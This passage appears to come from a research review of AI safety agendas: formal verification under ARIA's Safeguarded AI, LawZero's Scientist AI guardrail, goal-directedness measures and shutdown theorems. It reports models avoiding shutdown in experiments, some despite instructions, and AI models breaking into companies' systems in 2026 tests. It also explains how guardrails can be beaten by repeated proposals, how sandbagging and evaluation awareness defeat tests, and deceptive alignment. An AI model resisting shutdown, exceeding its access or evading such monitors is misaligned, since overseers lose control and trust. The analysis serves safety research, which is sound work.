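Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and parts of self-driving cars, and scientists write them for epidemics and particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues think writing a model by hand gives the best understanding of its assumptions and of where they stop holding. They doubt hand-written models will be accurate enough for an AI that deals directly with people, the economy or ecosystems.

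Learned models can cover more, but many machine-learning methods make confident but wrong predictions in new situations. To address this, Dalrymple and colleagues prefer to learn a probability distribution over many theories, so that the system can estimate its own uncertainty. Scientist AI uses the same idea for its guardrail. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest testing such a model by checking whether it gives enough weight to theories that scientists have already proposed. This is a behavioral test, although it has a better outside standard than most. Developers could also inspect the network with interpretability tools, but they would then have to calibrate those tools.

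Still, a learned world model need not share all the weaknesses of RLHF. Its developers can compare its predictions with what later happens, so they don't depend on a human rater who might be flattered or misled. Bad generalization, one of Dung and Mai's conditions for failure, clearly applies to world models too. Another, the difficulty of evaluation, applies less, mainly to predictions of events that are rare or far in the future.

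The third route matters most in practice because the largest program in the field chose it: Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes that frontier models draft pieces of a world model by talking to domain experts and reading scientific papers and data. People would then review every change, much as programmers review each other's code. The drafting models would be roughly as capable as humans, while the controller that the gatekeeper checks could be far more capable. Limiting the drafting models is sensible, since a weaker AI is presumably less able to hide something from its reviewers.

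But the drafting models are products of mainstream training. This workflow depends on reviewers recognizing an accurate world model, just as RLHF depends on raters recognizing good answers. Suppose a draft contains 100 safety-relevant mistakes and reviewers catch each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The chance that they catch them all is only 37%. A misaligned AI could do more damage with fewer mistakes by choosing the kind that reviewers tend to overlook. Ammann acknowledges this danger, so she does not want to automate world modeling fully.

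Her stronger reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are written down. Rival experts and regulators can examine a world model for months, run it on historical cases and search for situations in which it gives absurd results, whereas an RLHF rater judges one answer at a time, usually quickly. This gives reviewers of a world model an advantage over RLHF raters, though it shrinks as world models grow larger and AI systems change them faster.

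### Who vouches for the specification

The specification raises the same question. In Dalrymple's example for an AI controller, the probability that it harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing must be below one in 10,000. The formula is short because most of its content is in the word "harmed". Under the definition in an appendix to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, an event causes harm, roughly, if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Somebody still has to specify how good each outcome is and what the default should be. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point.

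Experts can write specifications for limited properties, such as keeping a drone inside a safe region, without help from AI. Ammann points out that a specification need only list the states the system must not enter, which is much easier than describing everything people want. However, the list could omit a state that should be forbidden.

For broader notions of harm, developers could try to learn the specification from data about human preferences. The reward model in RLHF already does this, and its problems would carry over. Even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data do not uniquely determine a person's preferences, and the inferred preferences can depend heavily on assumptions about how people's choices reflect what they want. Even a correct proof that a plan satisfies a faulty reward model does not protect against the fault. A strong planner would also tend to find the plans that the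 reward model overrates.

Some intermediate designs have a specification written in logic but use a neural network to decide what counts as, for example, an injury. Developers would probably check that network on labeled examples, which is again behavioral testing. For a chatbot, developers might instead require that it never give advice it believes to be harmful. They would then need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, and deception probes do not yet provide one.

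AI can also help people write specifications by proposing candidates, finding counterexamples, and producing cases where two candidates give different results. People would still make the decisions, but the AI would influence which cases they saw.

### Whether the world can be modeled well enough

The most detailed written criticism is Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that certain internal bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or even about what would happen if a transistor failed. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk in place.

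Dickson expects the threats people worry about most to be much harder to model than a landing. He argues that predicting how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, leading researchers could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. The simulation would also need accurate initial data about the body, and Google needed several years and 1.4 petabytes of data to map a millionth of a human brain.

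Martinez Suñe, in a comment on Dickson's post, objects that the approach does not depend on guaranteeing a zero failure rate, because a specification can allow some probability of harm. Ammann adds that a cautious model does not have to predict everything. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she writes, one could check whether any of its proteins would interact with the proteins on a human cell's surface in a way that lets it in. Each check would involve only a tiny patch of membrane. The method would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

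Ammann's example shows that Dickson overstates how much detail a proof requires, but it also shows how a specification can be too narrow. A check on whether a virus can enter cells would miss a second route to harm that Dickson had mentioned, in which someone uses gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human cells. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, proposes something simpler in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and a gatekeeper would ensure that synthesis machines make nothing else. This is much more plausible to prove, but it leaves the biological judgments entirely to the board.

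In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biological proposals would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In the discussion under Ammann's post, he also objects that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but about the need for guarantees on near-future AI in general when they discuss importance. He calls the agenda "vaporware" and asks for a demonstration. He likes the idea of monitoring systems while they run, but says it would be pointless if people had a guarantee.

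The remark about monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee is conditional and the monitor checks whether the condition still holds. The complaint about shifting domains is harder to answer. Ammann herself says the approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but is unpromising for chatbots. Another commenter asked how anyone would write a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI will not exploit it. One reader suggested treating people as safe from any message shorter than a certain number of bits, but conceded that nobody knows the number.

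Dalrymple and colleagues make a more general argument for optimism. They argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would have to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's knowledge could be spread across its weights in a form nobody can read, and a gatekeeper needs a model that people can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behavior could be both highly accurate and interpretable. They suggest allowing for a set of possible behaviors instead, which brings back the problem of over-approximation.

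Developers would also need mainstream testing to decide whether a gatekeeper is strong enough for a given AI. Ammann intends the approach for systems that are too dangerous to use directly but not capable enough to discover and exploit new physics by computation alone. Developers would need capability tests to check that an AI is below that limit, and a model that sandbagged on those tests could appear less capable than it is. The gatekeeper's proofs would then rest on a world model that lacked the physics the AI was using.

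### Software and other narrow domains

The case for independence is strongest in software. People defined the programming language, so they can know exactly what a program does, which they can't know about a cell. The world model is mostly a list of permitted inputs and of things an attacker can do. Sometimes the specification already exists. When an AI translates an old program into a safer language, for example, the verifier can check that the new program does the same as the old one.

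Formal verification also has a track record. In a program run by the US defense research agency DARPA about a decade ago, verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by hired testers, including on a helicopter that carries a crew. The attacks were a kind of testing, but they had nothing to do with RLHF or with how an AI behaves when it recognizes a test. The seL4 proofs would remain just as valid if every mainstream alignment method failed.

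Proofs about learned systems are at an earlier stage. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker describes training a network to add numbers, automatically extracting its algorithm as Python code, and proving that the code adds all numbers correctly. The speaker calls this a toy example. The proof covers the extracted program, so anyone who wanted a guarantee would run that program instead of the network.

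Even in software, the world model can be wrong. Attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. The 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems involved a similar mistake, since the testers wrongly believed that the test environment was offline. A valid proof that the models could do no outside harm from an isolated environment would not have protected those companies, but a verified barrier on the actual connection might have.

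Verified software could limit what a misaligned AI can do, for example by making it harder for the AI to leave its container or take over a power grid. One commenter notes that it would also help protect a well-aligned model from theft. But it does not make an AI aligned, and Hatfield-Dodds says it is no substitute for work on AI safety. So formal verification is most independent of mainstream alignment where it addresses only part of the danger, and much of that part is computer security.

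### How ARIA's program changed

Arb Research distinguishes two ways guaranteed-safe AI might help. It could get trustworthy products, such as code, out of AIs that nobody fully trusts, or it could contain a dangerous AI behind a gatekeeper. Safeguarded AI started in 2024 with the gatekeeper as its central idea. Dalrymple, its first director, hoped to demonstrate the approach in at least one narrow domain and eventually to persuade governments and companies to use frontier AI only inside such systems. The program has since moved toward producing trustworthy code.

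The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA canceled the main machine-learning phase. According to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the chosen team would have spent 2026 and 2027 training AI systems for the gatekeeper workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that each recent frontier model had been more capable than he expected, so many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would probably arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into software tools for modeling and proof.

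ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and put cybersecurity first. According to its *Safeguarded AI* program page, the agency had wanted to show a safer way to give people access to powerful AI than an ordinary chat service. That plan assumed companies might keep high-risk models off the open market, and they had not. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann succeeded him as director. Her revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), published in May, says timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. A funding call that closed in July invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to attack them.

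The program runs until the end of 2027 and has few measured results so far. In the project ARIA features, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those supply chains, and began working with companies. ARIA's account includes no figures on cost, reliability or safety. Dalrymple originally aimed for an AI system that performed better and more robustly than existing operations, potentially worth billions of pounds. Hatfield-Dodds's request for a demonstration has therefore not been met, at least for physical systems.

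The change of course has made the program more dependent on mainstream AI development, because the plan is now to use general frontier models instead of training specialized ones. Mainstream development may also benefit from the program. Dalrymple hopes that AI companies will train their models on ARIA's tools, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of test cases. For tasks with a good specification, the checker would replace an unreliable training signal with a reliable one. But a model that could choose its own specification might still learn to prove something trivial.

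Dickson predicted that AI would help with proofs much sooner than with modeling, and it now does help with proofs. In early 2025, Ammann reported that AI systems had gone from solving 26% to 63% of the problems in the miniF2F theorem-proving benchmark in about a year. Later that year, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) described a system that writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. One of the main reasons verification stayed small was that writing proofs required scarce specialists, and this progress makes that less of an obstacle.

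It does much less for the world model. A mathematician can often read a theorem in a few minutes and check that it is the one they wanted. A specification for a power grid, along with the model behind it, could run to thousands of pages, and a proof checker would also accept a proof about the wrong grid. Ammann writes that as proving becomes automatic, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions that people have to audit. She adds that how much AI can help with this work depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she lists as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. If they don't, mainstream alignment will have failed, and people who want to verify anything new will have to write the world models themselves or check the work of an AI they can't trust.

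## Non-agentic AI and the problem of showing that a system is not an agent

An AI with no aims of its own would have no reason to deliberately put mistakes into a world model or to flatter the people who review it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. Bengio then founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to develop it.

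In LawZero's overview *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write that agency rests on affordances (the ways a system can act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, all of which vary by degree. They want to limit the first two and increase the third. Developers can check affordances mostly by looking at what a system is connected to, although the testers in the 2026 hacking incidents got this wrong. Goal-directedness is much harder to check because it depends on what a very capable network has learned.

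### How Scientist AI would work

To answer a question, Scientist AI's inference engine would ideally weight every theory T from its world model by how probable T is given the data:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(answer | question, T) × P(T | data)

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well. A new drug has a 1% chance of harming a patient according to one theory and a 41% chance according to the other. The right answer is the average, 21%, but a system that had settled on the first theory would give 1%.

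No computer can go through every theory, so developers would train a neural network to approximate these probabilities, called the Bayesian posterior. The training objective has a single best solution, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the network closer to it. They contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

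Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) work out the design in more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the network the Predictor. A second component, the Explainer, generates statements that might help answer a question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns probabilities to those statements and uses those probabilities to form its answer.

Two restrictions on training are supposed to keep the Predictor from acquiring goals. One is contextualization, which tags every record either as an established fact (a measurement, a program's output or a proof) or as something somebody said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the data records only that the website made this claim on a certain date. The Predictor also has to estimate whether the claim is true, because the truth helps explain why people say what they say. Users later ask questions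 with the fact tag, so they should get an estimate of what is true instead of a guess at what a person would say. In its introduction to an interview with Bengio, 80,000 Hours stresses that the tags are there from the beginning of training, so the model should not blur the two categories.

The other restriction, consequence invariance, is that training must not reward the Predictor, or select one version of it over another, because of what happens when people use its answers. RLHF breaks this rule, since it rewards answers for their effect on raters. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including publishing its own answers.

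### The guardrail

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues foresee Scientist AI helping human scientists, helping researchers build smarter AI more safely, and acting as a guardrail on ordinary agents. The guardrail comes first, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), which gives Claude and Gemini as examples of systems the guardrail would monitor.

*AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Before the agent can do so, the Predictor Q estimates the probability of a harmful event H with and without the patch. The guardrail blocks the action if

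logit Q(H | act) − logit Q(H | do nothing) ≥ α

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) and people choose the limit α. Like the gatekeeper in ARIA's original plan, the guardrail stands between a powerful AI and the world, but it relies on an estimate where the gatekeeper would demand a proof.

This rule mostly measures relative increases in risk. With α = 0.5, it blocks a patch that raises the chance of a serious outage from 0.1% to 0.2%, a rise of 0.69, and allows one that raises it from 40% to 50%, a rise of 0.41. Ten actions that each fall just short of the limit can together raise a 0.1% risk to about 13% if their effects add up. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the actions, but anyone deploying the rule would first have to establish how the individual increases combine. The rule also depends on doing nothing being the cautious choice, which it isn't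 if the patch closes a security hole that attackers are already using.

An agent may also get many attempts. If a guardrail misses 1% of harmful proposals and the misses are independent, an agent that submits 100 versions of a harmful proposal has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Showing the guardrail the earlier proposals, which the design allows, would help.

### What LawZero has published and built

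LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the 2026 paper in July as a formal safety case. The paper contains definitions, theorems and informal arguments but no experiments. It lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm for it. Four of the paper's sixteen authors work at Arb Research, so the Shallow Review is not a fully independent source on this agenda.

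In one of its experiments on ordinary language models, described on its research page, LawZero disturbed a model's activations while it processed one sentence, either by masking some of them or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence was affected. Models from three families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, could often identify the sentence with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to distinguish masking from noise. Developers sometimes use masking during training, so the team discusses whether a model could detect it and thereby recognize that it is in training.

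LawZero now has the means to build something larger. It started in 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. In July 2026 it announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI, and in September it announced a commitment of up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

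### How agency could return

A network could learn goal-directed computation because it helps with prediction. To predict a strong chess player's next move, a network probably has to do something like search for good moves. This search is harmless as long as it only informs the forecast, but similar computation could begin to select the Predictor's own answers for their effects. The worst case would be deceptive alignment, in which the Predictor keeps its prediction error low during training so that it can pursue a different goal later, just as a deceptively aligned system trained on human ratings would keep its ratings high.

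Planning also helps in choosing what to think about. The Explainer has to find useful statements among an enormous number of possibilities, and a version with tools would also have to decide which database to search. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would allow a learned component to make such choices only if its success is measured by better prediction on the fixed data.

Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run if the published forecast is below one half, and a 95% chance otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 95% would then both be accurate. Accuracy alone does not determine which to publish, yet the choice largely decides whether the bank survives. In other cases, no forecast is accurate. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a jam is forecast, so the chance of a jam is 90% if the forecast is below one half, and 10% otherwise. The best forecast is then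 50%, which is off by 40 percentage points.

The 2025 proposal removes this feedback by having the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, but the answer may be wrong about the world in which people read the forecast. In the 2026 version, ordinary program code outside the network picks among the accurate forecasts. Somebody is still steering the outcome, but through a written rule that people can audit. For the bank, the rule might be to publish the forecast with the lower predicted harm.

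Users can also turn a fully passive Predictor into part of an agent. A short program lists possible actions, asks the Predictor how likely each is to achieve some goal, carries out the best one and repeats. A better Predictor makes the agent more capable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge this, and their guarantees cover neither such agents nor deliberate misuse. If the program also uses the Predictor as its guardrail, the agent and the guardrail make the same mistakes. A search for the most effective action that passes the guardrail would then tend to find actions whose harm the Predictor underestimates. Planners that use a flawed world model have the same problem.

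### Arguing from the training objective

LawZero's main argument that the Predictor will not be an agent is based on how developers would train it. The exact Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so its predictions are not chosen to bring about one future over another. It may include detailed theories about malicious agents without acting like one. A real network will only approximate the posterior, so the remaining question is what kind of errors it will make.

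Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the risk of H by more than a set amount. They group all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any loss level among randomly initialized networks, and let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share. Then

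P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a trillion and training multiplied it by at most a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If training could multiply R by up to a hundred billion, the bound would be 10%. In practice, nobody can directly compute R or the multiplier.

The paper argues that R is small because serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would cause such harm only by wrongly approving 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio similarly says that agentic predictors take up an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

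The calculation depends mainly on the mistakes being close to independent. The paper offers it only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network reuses the same internal features across many inputs, so one learned tendency, such as giving too much weight to reassuring language, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If one Predictor in a million had that tendency, R would be at least one in a million. An appendix to the paper describes a version of this problem: the rarity could collapse if harmful errors lie along directions where many networks with the same loss differ.

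C should be small because training contains no signal that points toward harmful outcomes. The paper illustrates this with a marker that moves left or right along a line, partly in response to the Predictor's published forecasts. Because the line is symmetric about 0, a Predictor that meets the formal condition of consequence invariance would have to draw the marker toward −5 as much as toward +5, so it cannot draw the marker toward +5 from every starting point. It could still draw the marker toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection this condition gives depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyze. The paper also imposes the condition on the training process rather than on every trained Predictor, since an imperfect network will almost certainly violate it somewhere.

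This argument relies on a neural network, an optimizer and the expectation that the network will generalize well, as mainstream methods do. But it involves no human ratings or rewards for outcomes, so a Predictor could not learn to please raters the way an RLHF-trained model can.

### Whether the design argument needs a detector

Defenders can reply that a detector for hidden goals is necessary only if training is likely to produce such goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concede that a network may have beliefs that never appear in its verbal explanations. They say their guarantees do not require fully solving the problem of getting a model to reveal such beliefs, which is known as eliciting latent knowledge. The bound applies to any coordinated pattern of errors, whether it comes from a hidden planner or ordinary inaccuracy.

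The theorem supports the reply if its conditions hold, and the proof from those conditions takes only a few lines. But the conditions describe how an actual network learns, and someone has to find out whether they hold.

Training has to bring the network close to the posterior on the questions that matter for safety, which may be a small share of all questions. If 1% of training questions concern safety and the Predictor is badly wrong on one in a thousand of those, the errors affect one question in 100,000 and hardly change the average loss. The design requires developers to give safety questions a minimum weight in training, which reduces the problem, but an agent can still search for the remaining errors.

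The network also has to generalize. The 2026 paper says its approach turns the usual problem of generalizing from training to real use into an optimization problem, because the posterior already defines the right answer to every question. But training can cover only some of the questions, and the network's answers to the rest depend on what it has learned, as with any other network. The paper assumes that errors become small on the questions people will ask, and Dung and Mai's rating of "safe" from bad generalization depends on that assumption.

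The fact tag also has to keep its meaning in areas with few verified facts. In mathematics, a statement tagged as a fact is one that somebody has proved. In politics or much of medicine, the network might learn that the tag means "what a careful expert would say". The two readings give the same answers wherever careful experts are right, so the training data may not distinguish them, just as conversations with allies could not distinguish the true bit from the required answer in Jayabahu's game. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that truth is the simpler explanation, since one fact can account for what many people say in many contexts. This argument is plausible for the boiling point of water but less plausible for a question on which most sources make the same mistake.

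They recommend testing the assumption behaviorally, by rephrasing questions, looking for contradictions and comparing pairs of questions that differ only in the tag. Proving the design argument's theorem requires no detector, but developers would still need tests to know whether the theorem applies to the network they have trained.

Developers could check the claim about C differently, by testing whether features that the optimizer responds to, such as gradients, predict which networks are dangerous among those with the same loss. This check would use more than the networks' answers, but it would require examples of dangerous Predictors, which researchers would probably have to make deliberately as model organisms. The paper also proposes searching for dangerous Predictors among the results of many training runs. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but the claim could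 still be false if the search found none.

### Testing for agency through behavior

Behavioral tests can target agency more directly. By design, telling the Predictor that a certain answer will be published should change its forecasts of the future but not its beliefs about the past. Testers could therefore ask whether a piece of finished code contains a security flaw, and vary only what the Predictor knows about how people will use the answer. The probability it reports should stay the same because the code does. If the probability falls whenever the answer would decide whether the code gets released, the Predictor may be trying to influence that decision.

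Evaluation awareness and rare triggers could make this test unreliable, as they could any behavioral test. The Predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot look up its earlier answers. It could still coordinate its answers by reacting to the same cue each time, much as a backdoored model reacts to its trigger.

A Predictor without goals has no motive to cheat on a test, but testers can't assume it has no goals when that is what the test is supposed to show. The better defense is that testers can check many of a Predictor's answers without asking human raters for their opinion, by comparing forecasts with later events and mathematical claims with proofs. They still depend on mainstream testing practice for choosing questions and spotting evaluation awareness, but much less for scoring.

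Consequence invariance also limits what developers may do with a failed test. If they train twenty Predictors and keep the one whose answers seem to have the best effects, they have selected it for its consequences, which the design prohibits during training. Repeatedly adjusting the training until a Predictor passes a steering test would create similar pressure, and might favor one that steers in ways the test misses. A test result is most informative if developers use it to reject the design rather than to choose among the Predictors it produces.

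### Looking for goals inside the network

White-box methods face an extra difficulty with a Predictor, because a good model of the world has to represent what people, companies and other AIs want. A probe for goals would therefore find many of them, and researchers would need to distinguish goals that the network represents as belonging to others from any goal that determines the network's own answers.

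A causal experiment might distinguish a goal the network uses from one it attributes to a person it models. Researchers could strengthen the representation of the goal and check which answers change. If the goal belongs to a modeled person, forecasts about that person should change. If harm estimates on unrelated questions all shift in the direction that would serve the goal, the network may be using it. But researchers would again have to calibrate the method on networks whose goals they already knew, and judge the result by the network's answers. The method therefore depends on behavioral testing for its calibration, though it doesn't need humans to rate which answers are good.

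The Explainer's statements are in plain language, and the Predictor's probabilities for them must be consistent with one another and improve the final prediction. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support the answer should therefore increase the training loss. This is a stronger constraint than an ordinary chain of thought has, since a model can often reach its answer without relying on the reasoning it writes down. However, the Predictor may also answer directly, without the Explainer, and beliefs that it cannot put into words would not appear in the explanations. In his talk, Bengio accordingly promises only that the system won't lie, and says that it may withhold knowledge.

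LawZero's own experiment suggests another complication for white-box testing. A network that can detect masking or added noise in its activations may also detect other interventions and treat them as signs of a test. The experiment involved only simple disturbances and direct questions about them, so this problem is possible but not yet established.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A formal measure could replace the vague question "is it an agent?" with one that has a numerical answer. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) treats a system as an agent, roughly, if it would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. The paper provides algorithms that identify agents from experiments in which researchers change causal relationships and observe what else changes.

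MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MacDermott is also an author of the 2025 Scientist AI proposal. To calculate MEG for a goal U, take every average level of U that a system could achieve, and for each level find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies pursue U to different degrees and are otherwise as random as possible. The score is how much better the best of them predicts the system's actual choices D than a uniform guess among the n options does:

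MEG = max E[log₂ π′(D | situation) − log₂(1/n)]

Here π′ ranges over those policies, and the average is over the system's actual choices.

Take a forecaster that announces "rain" or "dry" each day. Half of all days are rainy, and a shop sells more umbrellas whenever the forecast is "rain". With two options and the same stakes every day, the best π′ favors the goal exactly as often as the forecaster does. If a is the share of announcements that favor the goal, the formula reduces to

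MEG = 1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

so the score runs from 0 to 1 bit.

| Forecaster | MEG for accuracy | MEG for umbrella sales |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 90% of rainy days and 90% of dry days | 0.53 | 0 |
| Says "rain" every day | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always right, except on a random 1% of days, when it says "rain" whatever the weather | 0.95 | 0.00007 |

The first forecaster is honest, and it still gets a substantial score for pursuing accuracy. Even a good Predictor will have some goal-directedness by this measure, so developers need to show that its score is low for goals about the world outside its answers. There are many such goals, and developers would have to think of the relevant ones or search for them.

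In the bottom row, the forecaster sells umbrellas on purpose but rarely, like a model that waits for a good opportunity. Its score for sales over all days is almost zero, but it would be 1 if measured only on the 1% of days when it acts. Even if an observer guessed its exact goal, umbrella sales on those days, the average score over all days would be only 0.01. MEG therefore cannot make up for a test that leaves out the situations in which the system acts on its goal.

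Kenton and colleagues' criterion suggests an experiment on the same forecasters, in which researchers rearrange the shop so that "dry" forecasts sell umbrellas and let each forecaster learn about the change. The honest forecaster goes on as before, while one whose goal is sales starts forecasting "dry". This tests the reason for the behavior better than counting forecasts does, but the researchers must still include the 1% of days. The criterion also gives an awkward result when forecasts influence what they predict. An honest forecaster of umbrella sales whose announcements affect those sales would also change its numbers to stay accurate, so it would count as an agent with accuracy as its goal.

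*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more general doubt in its title. In the umbrella example, the score clearly depends on which goals and days the observer chooses, but two observers who chose the same ones would get the same score.

Formal measures do not rely on human ratings or deception labels from mainstream methods. However, applying them to a large network requires a sample of its behavior, so evaluation awareness and rare triggers are still problems. It also requires a causal model of how the network's answers affect the world, and someone has to check that model, just as they would check the world model behind a proof.

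### Versions built on existing language models

Fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualized data would be the quickest way to get a guardrail, but LawZero's safety case does not cover such a system. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues specify that the Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, though they say experiments with a Predictor that did could provide evidence about the advantages of their approach.

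A pretrained model has already learned to imitate people, including people who deceive others or protect themselves. It has also learned from text without tags, which undermines the argument that it would distinguish facts from claims from the start. Fine-tuning would have to remove habits that a Predictor trained from scratch might never acquire, and Hubinger and colleagues' backdoor experiment shows that later training can fail to remove hidden misbehavior. A model that had already gone through RLHF would also have been rewarded for its effects on raters, which consequence invariance is meant to prevent.

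The bound C × R would also provide much less assurance. R describes how rare dangerous Predictors are before training starts. There is at least an argument that coordinated errors are rare in randomly initialized networks, but it does not apply to a Predictor made from a language model, which starts with organized knowledge of people, plans and tests. Developers would have to estimate R for that starting point, mainly with the behavioral and white-box tests they already use on language models.

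An interim guardrail could still be useful. It would answer narrow questions about harm, keep no memory and have no ability to act, and developers could score its forecasts against what happened. But if it came from the same family of models as the agent it monitored, the two would probably share some blind spots, as Yang's two AI judges did. Before relying on the guardrail, developers could run Yang's comparison on it by counting how many of the harmful actions it misses are also missed by an ordinary AI monitor. Repeating the comparison on a Predictor trained from scratch would show how much independence the new training had added, at least for harms that testers can recognize.

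## Getting agent foundations results into trained systems

Results in agent foundations usually take the form "if an agent meets certain conditions, it will behave in a certain way." Current AI systems are neural networks shaped by training, so nobody can write the conditions into them directly. To apply a theorem to a network, someone has to get the network to meet the theorem's conditions and then check that it does.

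### Three uses of theory

Theorists could replace current training by deriving a learning algorithm whose safety follows from its mathematics. If this worked, it would be very independent of mainstream methods, because the resulting system would not depend on human ratings. But nobody has one that can compete with large neural networks. Approximating an ideal algorithm with a network, as LawZero plans to do with the Bayesian posterior, brings back the question of what the network has learned.

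Theory can also guide current training by identifying a property worth aiming for and a way to test for it. Developers would then instill the property with reinforcement learning and check for it with behavioral tests or interpretability tools, so they would depend on mainstream methods for both steps.

Finally, theory can show that some plans cannot work. An impossibility proof stays valid even if RLHF fails completely, so this looks like the only use of theory that doesn't currently depend on mainstream methods. Whether it is independent of them depends on what people conclude from the proof.

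### What the shutdown theorems rule out

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when people ask it to, does not try to prevent or cause the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues posed a broader version in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where much of agent foundations began.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later proved a theorem about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone, or try to stop anyone from pressing it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists the theorem's six conditions, which include that the agent has transitive preferences, plans by predicting its own later choices, and doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen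 when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) compares the safe case to a knife edge. If an agent values a short run and a long run at 10 each, it has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button, but it gains one if the value of the long run rises to 10.01.

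This is enough to reject some plans without testing any network. If a developer proposes an agent that meets all of the theorem's conditions and hopes it will usually be indifferent to shutdown, the theorem applies because the proposal stipulates those conditions.

Thorstad argues that existing theorems need substantial further assumptions to show that real AI systems will resist shutdown, especially in the cases that matter most, where continuing would cause an existential catastrophe. An agent that valued human welfare among other things might have good reason to stop. Thorstad also describes a dog that wants to eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when told to, so its wish to eat doesn't determine how it responds to a command. An agent could likewise object to tampering with its own shutdown button, but the theorem's assumptions exclude such agents.

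In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When instructed to allow shutdown, o3 still avoided it in 2% of runs, GPT-5 in 0% and Grok 4 in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that explaining how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. The models may have been confused about their instructions, and the theorem cannot show whether they were.

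An impossibility result doesn't depend on mainstream methods when researchers use it to reject a plan that states its own assumptions. But using it to predict what a trained model will do requires evidence about the model, which currently comes mostly from behavioral tests. Even correctly rejecting a plan lowers the chance that every agenda fails only if people then work on something better.

### Thornley's proposal: POST-agency

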